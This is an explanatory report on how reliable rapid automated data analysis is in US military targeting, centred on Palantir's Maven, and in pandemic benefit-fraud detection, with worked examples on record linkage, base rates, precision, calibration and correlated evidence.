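# The reliability of rapid automated data analysis in military and civil government decisions

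## How machines turn very large datasets into findings

Rapid automated data analysis is the use of software to search, match, score and summarise more records than an organisation's staff could read, quickly enough for officials to act on the results within hours or even seconds. Armed forces use it to find targets and follow an opponent's movements. Government agencies use it to pick out tax returns, benefit claims and loan applications that look wrong. The software reduces the records to a few findings, such as "this building is a missile store" or "this claimant has applied before under another name".

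An officer deciding whether a building belongs on a target list may never have seen it. She may work from a satellite picture with a box around one roof, an entry from a database of enemy sites and perhaps a paragraph about recent activity nearby. A caseworker deciding whether to pay or stop a benefit claim may never have met the claimant, and may work from a form, a risk score and a note that the same bank account appears on three other claims. Both are judging a digest of data that other people collected and software sifted. If the digest is wrong and nobody notices, the officer may put a school on the target list and the caseworker may leave a family without money.

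### Who gathers the data, who analyses them and who decides

Many people work on a target before an American aircraft strikes it. Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, following an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi, outlines the process. A commander, perhaps at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, asks for options for a particular scenario. An intelligence directorate (J2) uses satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, which also holds "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches munitions to targets. A lawyer advises on the consequences, but the commander decides. Planners in J5 turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff in J3 break the plan into air tasking orders for up to two days ahead. Military staff used software for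 this work long before the present wave of AI, mostly to estimate blast effects and likely civilian harm.

Fewer people usually handle a benefit claim. The claimant supplies most of the data on a form, and other agencies hold records that confirm or contradict it. An analysis unit compares the form with those records, and the agency that runs the programme pays or refuses. The claimant can contest a refusal afterwards, but the people inside a building on a target list have no chance to correct the data about them.

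Two American systems show how the analysis works in practice. The Maven Smart System (Maven), which the data-analytics company Palantir builds for the US military, combines many data feeds and supports targeting and command. The civil example is the "fraud prevention engine" of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, an oversight body set up at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The committee oversaw more than $5 trillion in relief spending, Federal News Network reported.

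### Software that advises and software that decides

Software makes a decision if its output takes effect without anyone's agreement, as when a payment system automatically blocks every claim from a listed bank account. Software that advises is usually called a decision-support system, and nothing happens until a person acts on its output.

Maven's official role is advisory. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, repeated this on American television in October 2026, and Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes his denial that AI is "picking the targets". Vincent Carchidi, an analyst at Forecast International,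 also holds that humans select all the targets, but he adds that the way the military uses the system means its staff cannot realistically validate the steps between generating a target and selecting it. The formal division of labour can therefore stay the same even when the human does almost none of the work.

Suppose a fraud engine flags one application in a hundred and staff look only at the flagged ones. The engine's output is advice to staff on the flagged application, but it comes close to deciding the other ninety-nine because no person will ever look at them. This problem matters more in civil decisions than in military ones.

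A false positive is something the software wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant marked as a fraudster or a clinic marked as a command post. A false negative is something it should have flagged but did not, such as a forged claim or a missile launcher. Most analysis software gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold. With the same data and model, lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false positives. Someone has to choose the threshold based on which error does more harm.

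### Taking in the feeds

Analysis starts with getting the data into one place, and for a long time this was most of the job. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, has said that staff once spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing them. His remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports came in incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes worked from paper printouts from terminals in different places. By 2024, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, a count that CSIS takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

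To combine feeds like these, software breaks each incoming item into standard fields (what it is, where, when, which sensor recorded it) and puts them on a common map or in a common table. This is fast because engineers write the conversion rules for a feed once, and computers then apply them to every later item, many at a time.

Converting records to a common format drops any information the format has no field for. An analyst's note that a source has been wrong before may be lost. Dates are especially easy to lose, since a system may keep the date a record entered the database but drop the date anyone last looked at the site. On a map, an observation from this morning and one from ten years ago can then appear as identical icons. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel and one of Maven's main architects, said on a U.S. Army War College podcast (2026) that AI is about data and about the governance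 that makes the data usable for algorithms. That governance includes deciding which date an icon shows.

### Matching records that refer to the same person or place

Records from different sources rarely share a reliable identifier, so the software has to work out whether "M. Keller, born 4 March 1981" in one file is the "Maria Keller" in another. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, set out the classic method in 1969, and many systems still use a version of it.

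The method compares two records field by field and asks how much each comparison should move one's opinion. It needs two probabilities for every field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when the two records really do belong to the same person. It falls short of 1 because people mistype, move house and change their names.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, in other words by coincidence.

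When a field agrees, the software adds a match weight of log(m/u) to the total. When it differs, the software adds log((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point in the total doubles the odds that the records match.

Say a benefits office receives an application from Maria Keller and wants to find her earlier application in a file of five million records. One has her first name, surname and date of birth but a different postcode. The probabilities below are invented for the example.

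| Field | Result | m | u | Likelihood ratio | Weight (log₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 |
| Date of birth | agrees | 0.97 | 0.00005 | 19,400 | +14.2 |
| Postcode | differs | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.20 | −2.3 |
| First name | agrees | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 |
| **Total** | | | | **about 33 million** | **+25.0** |

This pattern of agreement is about 33 million times more likely if the two records belong to one person than if they belong to two. The office searched five million records, and we assume that exactly one is hers, so the odds that any given record was hers were about one to five million before the comparison. Multiplying the two gives odds of 6.6 to 1, or a probability of about 87 percent, so roughly one in eight records that match this well would belong to a stranger.

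Suppose the old form had no first name. The total drops to 18.5, the likelihood ratio to about 369,000, and the probability to 7 percent. In a file that size, two or three strangers will share her surname and birthday by chance. If the office doesn't know whether she ever applied before, both probabilities are lower.

The sum also assumes that fields agree or disagree independently, which is not true within families. Twins, for example, share a surname, a birthday and usually an address. Using an average *u* also causes errors in communities where a few surnames are very common. Two strangers there share a surname far more often than 1 percent of the time, so the method overstates the evidence that their records match and produces more false matches among them.

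Comparing every record in a five-million-record file with every other would take about 12.5 trillion comparisons. To make the job feasible, systems compare only records that share something, such as a birth year, which specialists call blocking. Software that blocks on birth year will miss any true match if someone typed the year wrongly in one of the records.

Fellegi and Sunter's design sorted pairs of records into links, non-links, and a middle band that a clerk should examine by hand. A system that drops the middle band turns a weight of 25.0 into a plain "yes". The caseworker then sees one merged file, with no sign that the postcodes disagreed or that the match was 87 percent likely to be correct.

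The same problem arises with places. Software can match a roof in a satellite image to a database entry by coordinates, facility name and type. The match may have the right location but still mislead if the building has changed hands since someone wrote the entry, as happened with the school in Minab.

### Detecting objects in images

Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its imagery. Nobody can hire enough analysts to keep up, so computer-vision software reviews the images first.

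An object-detection model learns from images in which people have marked and named the objects of interest. Given a new image, it proposes many rectangles, assigns each one a label ("truck", "aircraft") and a confidence score, discards those that score below a threshold and merges the ones that overlap. The output is a list of labels with positions and times, which Maven shows to users as yellow boxes over live satellite or drone video. The model is fast because it performs the same fixed arithmetic on every image, and operators can run as many copies as they have processors for, so counting the vehicles in a car park takes almost no human effort.

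A label contains much less information than the image it describes. A model can only use the categories its makers gave it, so it either labels an unfamiliar type of vehicle as the nearest familiar one or misses it. The label "truck" doesn't indicate whether the truck carries rockets or flour. A person looking at the whole frame might notice a playground next to the building, but a model trained to detect military vehicles has no label for a playground and reports nothing there. In Maven, human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, and the platform lets them do this quickly. This mostly checks whether an object labeled as a truck is one, and does little to catch trucks the model missed.

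### Scoring and ranking cases

Once the records are in order, software can score each case. Fraud models commonly do this in one of two ways. A model can learn which combinations of features are associated with past cases that investigators confirmed as fraud. Or it can learn what ordinary applications look like and give high scores to unusual ones, which analysts call anomaly detection. Both methods produce a list with the most suspicious cases at the top.

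A model trained on confirmed fraud learns only from cases that investigators caught, so it will flag similar cases and miss the kinds of schemes that fooled them. Anomaly detection flags unusual cases, including many honest people whose circumstances are unusual. A score also combines many separate reasons into one number. A caseworker who sees "92" cannot tell whether it reflects a fake employer or two recent changes of address, and has little idea what to check.

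Maven also produces rankings, but of ways to attack a given target. Its recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft and other weapons in the area and puts them in order. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, all of which a computer can measure. Information that is not in the database cannot affect the order, and a user in a hurry is unlikely to consider an option near the bottom of the list.

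### Mapping links

Some patterns appear only across many cases. Link analysis software treats people, bank accounts, phone numbers and addresses as points and connects any two that appear in the same record, so that clusters stand out. Federal News Network reported that the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee found one scheme in which a group of 100 people submitted 450 applications across 24 states and drew $2.6 million from the pandemic loan programmes. The applications averaged under $6,000 each, and an official in one state who read one of them might well have found nothing wrong. Ken Dieffenbach, the committee's executive director, said there are tens of thousands of similar cases.

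Military intelligence uses the same technique on calls, meetings and movements. It is fast because once the records are in one database, a computer can easily look up everything connected to a given phone number, whereas a person would have to search file by file. But a line on the chart shows that two things are connected, usually without showing why. Forty claims from one address might come from a fraud ring or a homeless shelter. A man who phones a militia commander every week may be his deputy or his brother. Every mistake in record matching also carries over to the chart and gets worse there, because when two strangers are merged into one person, each is linked to all the other's contacts.

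### Retrieving and summarising text

Agencies use language models, which are AI systems that produce text, to search and summarize written records, usually with a retrieval system. Software first cuts the documents into short passages and converts each into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a user types a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to it, and passes them with the question to the model, which writes an answer.

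The user gets a paragraph instead of a pile of documents. The answer takes seconds because most of the work on the documents was done before the question arrived. Information is lost in both retrieval and summarizing. Retrieval fetches a limited number of passages, and the report that contradicts all the others may rank just below the cutoff. The summary then tends to leave out qualifiers such as "possibly", or to present three reports that trace back to one informant as three confirmations. Language models can also write things that no passage contains.

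The language model can also receive the output of every earlier step. If the software has wrongly merged two people's records or mislabelled a building, the model will repeat the mistake in fluent prose along with everything else.

### The pandemic fraud engine

When Congress authorised the pandemic relief programmes, it told agencies to put speed first, and fraudsters took advantage. The committee has since used the records of those programmes to build its engine, training it on more than 5 million relief applications. The engine can review 20,000 applications a second and flags anomalies before the money goes out.

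The main attraction is that the engine flags suspect claims before the government pays them. An official then has to review the flag, whereas a government that pays first has to investigate, prosecute and try to recover the money. Dieffenbach said in House testimony in 2026 that the engine, had it existed at the start of the pandemic, would have flagged "at least tens of billions of dollars" in fraudulent claims. This is a retrospective estimate by the head of the committee that built the engine, and it leaves out how many honest applications the engine would also have flagged. The committee's analytics systems have recovered over $500 million so far, a much smaller but firmer figure.

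The other half of the American effort is record matching. The Treasury runs a database called Do Not Pay, which agencies consult before they make an award, and President Trump has ordered the department to share it as widely as the law permits. Renata Miskell, a Treasury official, told the same hearing that all federal programmes were on track to make full use of it by the end of the fiscal year. She also wants the Treasury to be able to query tax identification and Social Security numbers held elsewhere before a payment goes out. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, these fields have a very small *u*. Two strangers often share a surname but almost never share a Social Security number, so a match on one such field can be stronger evidence than matches on several weak ones.

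Automated analysis helps only if the data are accurate. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, warned at the hearing that looking for fraud with flawed data would give poor results. He also warned that rapid deployment without careful design had already led to unintended outcomes.

### Maven's history and design

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones had filmed far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over shortly afterwards and has been the main contractor since. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project and gradually took on targeting and command as well as image analysis.

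Maven is now widely used in the U.S. military and among its allies. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract for it worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding in the defence budget. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems by September. CSIS estimates that it has some 80,000 users, a figure projected from an earlier count using Palantir's own claim about growth. NATO allies also use Maven, and Poland is buying it for its entire armed forces at a cost of about $300 million, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The U.S. Army has been developing a standard eight-hour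 course for operators.

The platform's user works from a map that shows drone video, ground radar, signals intelligence, documents, the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations, and images from synthetic aperture radar, which works through cloud and at night. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user clicks on an object that the vision software has detected, compares the weapons that could reach it, chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those handovers were slow, but they also meant that another person looked at the detection.

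Forecast International summarizes Maven's role in targeting as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage a strike would do. Only some of the components are AI in any useful sense, and Carchidi acknowledges that his picture of the internal structure is somewhat speculative. The CSIS account rests largely on public demonstrations, Manson's interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. These sources give a fair idea of what the platform is supposed to do, but much less of how it behaves when something goes wrong.

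Language models were a late addition, and Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, onto classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to Maven. The platform's tools include Maven Threads, which analyses documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which supplies assistants with access to an organisation's own information. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

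Accounts differ on how close the language model comes to choosing targets. Carchidi writes that Claude did not detect objects in Maven or directly recommend targets; it coordinated other components, and Maven could run without it, though with more manual steps. The BBC's sources, who include former defence officials and contractors, several of whom spoke anonymously, describe a more direct role. In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's repost of the BBC's report of 5 October 2026, they said analysts organised satellite and drone imagery in Maven, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. One source, to whom Palantir had demonstrated the system, said officials often used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

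The two versions may be compatible. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from vision software. A model used this way doesn't detect objects in images itself, but it considerably influences which detections a commander hears about.

### Which language models Maven uses now

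According to the latest official accounts, Maven no longer uses Claude and runs on models from several other companies. The change followed a contract dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop terms barring Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". On 27 February 2026, a day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to phase out Anthropic's products, which he had labelled a supply chain risk.

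Removing Claude took longer than that. In mid-March, while the model was in use in operations against Iran, Stanley said that even starting the transition would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Later statements conflict. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). But the BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, including in military operations, and that the model was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The main migration may have happened early, with some users lagging behind, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

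Statements made since then have agreed. Sankar said on CBS on 11 October that the replacement had already happened, with no operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can download and run themselves. He did not say which model performs which task inside Maven. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that Sankar was speaking as a supplier to the US military.

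The courts have not forced a return to Claude. A California court struck down one of the two designations against Anthropic in August. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, and it remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic has challenged that ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

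Sankar also said that the users who build AI applications pick the models themselves. Two headquarters could therefore ask the same question of the same data and get answers from different models, and a commander would learn little about Maven's current answers from a test done when it ran on Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but neither remark measures how often the answers are right.

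## What it means for an analysis to be reliable

If a supplier tells a benefits agency that its fraud software is "95 percent accurate", the supplier could mean that the software finds 95 percent of fraudulent claims, that 95 percent of the claims it flags are fraudulent, or that it sorts 95 percent of all claims correctly. The same software can score 95 percent on one of these measures and 9 percent on another, so the agency needs to ask which one the supplier means.

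Five measures cover most of what people mean when they call an analysis reliable:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the system sorts correctly, counting both those it flags and those it leaves alone.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that the system was right to flag.
- *Recall* is the share of true cases that the system finds. With a recall of 95 percent, it misses one true case in twenty.
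- *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. If a well-calibrated system gives 500 findings a probability of 80 percent each, about 400 of them turn out to be true.
- *Stability* is how well the other four hold up when conditions differ from those in the training data.

### Why a good test can produce mostly false flags

Suppose an agency tests one million claims for fraud, and the test flags 95 percent of the fraudulent claims and 1 percent of the honest ones. Whether staff can trust a flag depends largely on the base rate, the share of claims that are fraudulent.

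| | 1,000 claims are fraudulent | 100,000 claims are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 950 | 95,000 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 50 | 5,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Precision | 8.7% | 91.3% |

If only 1,000 of a million claims are fraudulent, a test that sorts 99 percent of claims correctly will still place more than nine in ten of its flags on honest people. Accuracy is nearly useless for judging such a test, because software that never flagged anything would be wrong only about the 1,000 fraudulent claims and so would be more accurate, at 99.9 percent.

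The odds calculation from the record-matching example gives the same answer. A fraudulent claim is 95 times more likely than an honest one to set off the test (95 percent against 1 percent), so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 95. If the odds were 1 to 999 beforehand, they become 95 to 999, or about 9 percent. If they were 1 to 9, they become 95 to 9, or about 91 percent. In general, for a base rate *b*, a recall *r* and a false positive rate *f* (the share of honest claims that the test flags):

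precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Rapid analysis tends to lower the base rate. Analysts who are short of time look where they already suspect something, such as at a known missile base, where a fair number of the large vehicles are launchers. Software can search a whole country, where almost no large vehicles are launchers, so its precision will be much worse there even if it recognises launchers equally well in both places.

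A better test would help, but to reach a precision of 91 percent with only 1,000 fraudulent claims, it could wrongly flag only about 90 honest claims, compared with 9,990 now. Adding a second test is often more practical. If the agency ran the 10,940 flagged claims through another test that was equally accurate and whose errors were independent of the first test's, about 900 fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones would fail both. Precision would rise to 90 percent, though the agency would miss about 50 more fraudulent claims. But if both tests rely on the same out-of-date employment records, the second will flag many of the same honest people and precision will hardly improve.

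Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. To estimate precision, the agency can investigate a few hundred flagged claims and count how many are fraudulent. To estimate recall, it has to look for fraud among the claims the software passed, and in the example only 50 of those 989,060 claims are fraudulent. Investigators picking unflagged claims at random would go through almost 20,000, on average, for each fraud they found. Few agencies do this, so claims about recall often rest on frauds already discovered by other means. An agency that acts on flags without investigating them won't know its precision either, at least until the people it has wrongly accused complain, as they did in Michigan.

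### Confidence scores

Many systems attach a confidence score to each finding, and users naturally read "91 percent" as a probability. Sometimes the score is only a number the software uses to rank cases. Even a score that is a well-calibrated probability at one agency can be wrong at another. Suppose a supplier calibrates the fraud test at an agency where one claim in ten is fraudulent, and correctly gives each flag a confidence of 91 percent. If another agency buys the software and only one in a thousand of its claims is fraudulent, the software will still show 91 percent, although the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent is now 9 percent.

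Good calibration doesn't make a system useful, either. Software that gave every claim a 0.1 percent chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated at the second agency, but staff wouldn't know which claims to check. A system that puts nearly all the frauds at the top of the list but overstates their probability is more useful, because staff can still work down the list, as long as they don't treat the scores as probabilities.

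Calibration is hardest to check for decisions at the top of government, because there are so few of them. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises a commentary by a specialist in crisis decisions, who discusses the night in 2011 when Barack Obama's advisers considered whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The advisers had seen much the same intelligence but assessed it differently. The commentator imagines an AI system merging their assessments into a probability of 63.7 percent, and objects that the figure would look precise while hiding the disagreement and the assumptions behind it.

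Nobody could have tested the 63.7 percent figure either. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that outcome is also compatible with a forecast of 40 or 95 percent. Testing calibration takes hundreds of comparable forecasts with known outcomes. A tax agency can collect that many in a week, but there are too few comparable raids to test a forecast like this one.

### When conditions change

Someone acting on a single output needs to know how often the system is right in similar cases, which can differ widely from its average across a whole test. Suppose a vehicle detector is right on 95 percent of its test images. If nine-tenths of those images show open desert, where it is right 99 percent of the time, and the rest show towns, then it is right only 59 percent of the time in towns. An officer who relied on the 95 percent figure when looking at a town would trust the detector far too much. *From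 Reliability to Fit*, an article from the U.S. Army War College, makes the same point about predictions, arguing that a model's general reliability is not enough for a commander to judge whether it is prudent to act on a particular output about the future.

Civil systems have this problem when a programme's rules or claimants change. The pandemic fraud engine was trained on applications for relief money. A good record on those would be weak evidence that it would work well on disability claims, where the forms, claimants and kinds of fraud are different.

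Opponents also change conditions on purpose. Fraudsters learn which applications get through and copy them. In war, an enemy can attack the data directly, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* lists synthetic imagery, forged documents and mass disinformation among the ways to do it. According to the same article, decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix commercial and public sources with their own. Mixing sources probably improves results in tests where nobody is trying to fool the system, but it also gives an enemy more places to plant false data.

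Only a test of the whole system can show how reliable it is, because one component's output becomes the next one's input. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes military targeting systems in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as several kinds of algorithm chained together, each with its own flaws. Suppose a finding depends on five steps, such as detecting a vehicle, matching it to a record, linking it to a phone, scoring the result and writing the summary. If each step is right 95 percent of the time, the steps fail independently, and any mistake spoils the finding, the whole chain is right about 77 percent of the time. Real chains can do better if a later step catches earlier mistakes, or worse if a step that worked well on clean test data does badly on the faulty output of the step before.

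### When thousands of confirmations are worth almost nothing

Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, became U.S. Central Command's first AI adviser in 2023. In an interview published in November 2026, he described how a search for evidence can go wrong. A soldier suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks that a black pickup parked nearby may be linked to military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to confirm it, but the house may still be entirely the wrong target.

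This version of Moore's example comes from Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news outlet, which took it from the Fars news agency. It is a second-hand account in Persian from a country at war with the United States, so his exact words and emphasis are uncertain. The strike he described was hypothetical. But the problem is real regardless of the source, and simple arithmetic shows how large it can be.

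Suppose that before the search, the chance that the house has a military use is 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. The system finds five items, each three times more likely to turn up if the house is military than if it is civilian. If the items are independent, each one triples the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. The odds become 243 to 99, a probability of about 71 percent. But if all five items are copies of one report that five offices filed under different numbers, the odds triple only once, to 3 to 99, and the probability is about 3 percent.

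In practice, the items often come from a few shared sources. If three of the items come from one informant and two from a single intercepted call, there are only two independent pieces of evidence, and the probability is about 8 percent. An analyst can work this out only if the system has recorded where each item came from.

The independence assumption matters even more with 15,000 items. Suppose each item raises the odds that the house is military by only a tenth of one percent. If the items were all independent, together they would multiply the odds by more than three million, and the house would almost certainly be military. Anyone who treats many weak items as overwhelming evidence is relying on an assumption of this kind, usually without noticing.

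The soldier in Moore's example also asked only for evidence that supported his suspicion, which is a problem separate from duplication. If the records contain ten independent items about the house, five that each triple the odds and five that each cut them to a third, the items cancel out and the probability stays at 1 percent. A search for supporting evidence returns only the first five, so the soldier would put the probability at 71 percent. This can happen even if every item is genuine and the system does exactly what he asked.

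The number of results can also be uninformative because, in a city full of pickups and phones, the system might return about 15,000 items for any house a soldier asks about. A count of 15,000 is evidence that a house is military only to the extent that the system is more likely to return that many for a military house than for a civilian one. A headquarters could check this by running the same search on houses it knows to be civilian.

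According to Young Journalists Club, Moore proposes letting people examine the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before they decide. The soldier should also ask for evidence against his suspicion, which the software can find as quickly as evidence for it.

A second opinion from another agency may not help as much as it used to. The commentator whom HeadTopics summarises predicts that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will rely on the same underlying AI models and on overlapping data. A president could then receive several assessments that agree because they share a source. Separate agencies could easily share sources before AI, but a common model could also lead them to misread different documents in the same way.

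### Maven's published accuracy figures

The best-known figures for Maven's object recognition are now more than two years old. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The summary is undated, but the Lifeboat Foundation's *US Deploys “Project Maven” In Middle East As AI Warfare Underway* (2024) reported the same deployment on 1 March 2024, so the tests probably took place before then.

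It isn't clear which of the five measures the 60 percent is. It might be recall, meaning that Maven found 60 of every 100 military vehicles in the images, or it might be the share of objects that Maven named correctly once somebody had pointed them out. Neither would give its precision. A detector that finds 60 out of 100 tanks has the same recall whether it also labels five tractors as tanks or five hundred.

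The figures show a large gap between Maven and the analysts. If they are recall rates, Maven missed 40 of every 100 objects and the analysts missed 16. Maven's performance was also unstable. It had trained mostly on images of deserts, and its success rate fell in other surroundings. An average over mixed terrain would therefore be a poor guide to how it performs in, for example, a wooded valley in eastern Europe.

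Tests of object recognition don't measure target selection. A trained person can usually answer a recognition question, such as "is this a tank?", by checking the image. To select a target, someone has to work out who uses a building today, who is inside it and whether an attack would be lawful. A vision model could recognise every building in a city without helping much with those questions. Maven's map also outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue. These outlines presumably come from databases, and a test of object recognition would not show whether they are up to date.

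Maven has also changed a great deal since those tests. Its makers have added language models and have had more than two years to improve its vision software, so the old figures don't show how well it recognises a tank now. They are useful mainly as evidence that the armed forces were deploying the software when their own analysts did much better in tests.

Most of the public figures from 2026 measure quantity. In March, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reported more than 2,000 targets hit since the strikes on Iran began the week before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put the count at 13,000 after a month. If 1 percent of those targets were misidentified, American forces struck 130 wrong places; at 10 percent, the error rate reported for Israel's Lavender system, they struck 1,300. The count is consistent with either rate.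 O'Connor also cites former officials who think the AI systems largely performed as programmed, but a detector can perform as programmed and still mistake a water tank for a missile.

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Manson (2026) were still asking in March how well AI performs on the battlefield, with key details largely hidden from the public. The Pentagon may have good classified measurements, but there are some reasons to doubt that its testing has kept up. By February 2026 its AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI, according to a Government Accountability Office report that Young Journalists Club cites. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* reports that industry leaders have gained more influence over the testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial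 stake.

### Comparing machines with people

Defenders of these systems reply that people make mistakes too. If a commander switches the software off, a tired analyst will do the work, so they argue that the software should be judged by whether it makes more mistakes than the analyst. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian casualties by becoming better than people at identifying legitimate targets. He cited an analysis that found misidentification had caused about half of the US-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*.

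Work is right to compare a system's error rate with that of people doing the same job. If people get 10 percent wrong, a system that gets 5 percent wrong is a clear improvement, and an agency that rejects it for being imperfect will make more mistakes. But the Afghan figure measures the share of casualties that misidentification caused, not how often soldiers misidentified people. Suppose soldiers made 20 fatal misidentifications. Their error rate would be 0.2 percent if they had made 10,000 identifications in all, and 10 percent if they had made 200. Misidentification could account for half the casualties in both cases. Software that is wrong 2 percent of the time would be far worse than the soldiers in the first case and far better in the second.

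To measure the human error rate, researchers need to know what was really at the target, and after a strike they often don't. They also need to know which strikes involved AI. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths from air strikes, and *The Independent* asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error in a strike on 2 February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Central Command replied that after an internal investigation there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process. How far that answer can be trusted depends on whether the military's files reliably record the use of AI. If they don't, nobody can separate AI errors from analysts' errors well enough to compare them.

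Setting people and machines the same task is also hard. Suppose a set of images contains 1,000 military vehicles, spread evenly. Analysts who have time for a tenth of the images and a recall of 84 percent will find 84 vehicles. Software with a recall of 60 percent can go through every image and find 600. The analysts find a larger share of the vehicles in the images they examine, but the software finds about seven times as many in total. It also produces an unknown number of false detections that somebody has to check.

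Central Command uses the software and human analysts together. Its spokesman told Manson that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. The combination needs its own test because neither the 60 nor the 84 percent figure measures its performance. Checking the software's labels does little to recover the vehicles it missed, so the combined system could have high precision but poor recall.

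The human baseline may also change. Defense One (2026) reported on research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can become worse at doing it themselves, and found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring such effects. Analysts who have spent two years checking Maven's boxes might score below 84 percent if they retook the test, which would make the software look better by comparison even if it had not improved.

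Civil agencies can make a much fairer comparison. An agency could draw a sample of old claims, have caseworkers and software judge each one separately from the same file, and then pay investigators to establish whether it was fraudulent. If one claim in a thousand is fraudulent, a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about two frauds, so the sample should include extra claims that both caseworkers and software are likely to consider suspicious. The agency would then weight the results to reflect the whole population. This is slow and expensive, and investigators make mistakes too, but the agency would at least learn how often each method accuses an honest person.

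Even a fair comparison of error rates leaves out how often people use the system. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces are deploying AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If software halves the error rate but a headquarters uses it to strike ten times as many targets, the headquarters will hit five times as many wrong ones.

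## What faster analysis changes in a decision

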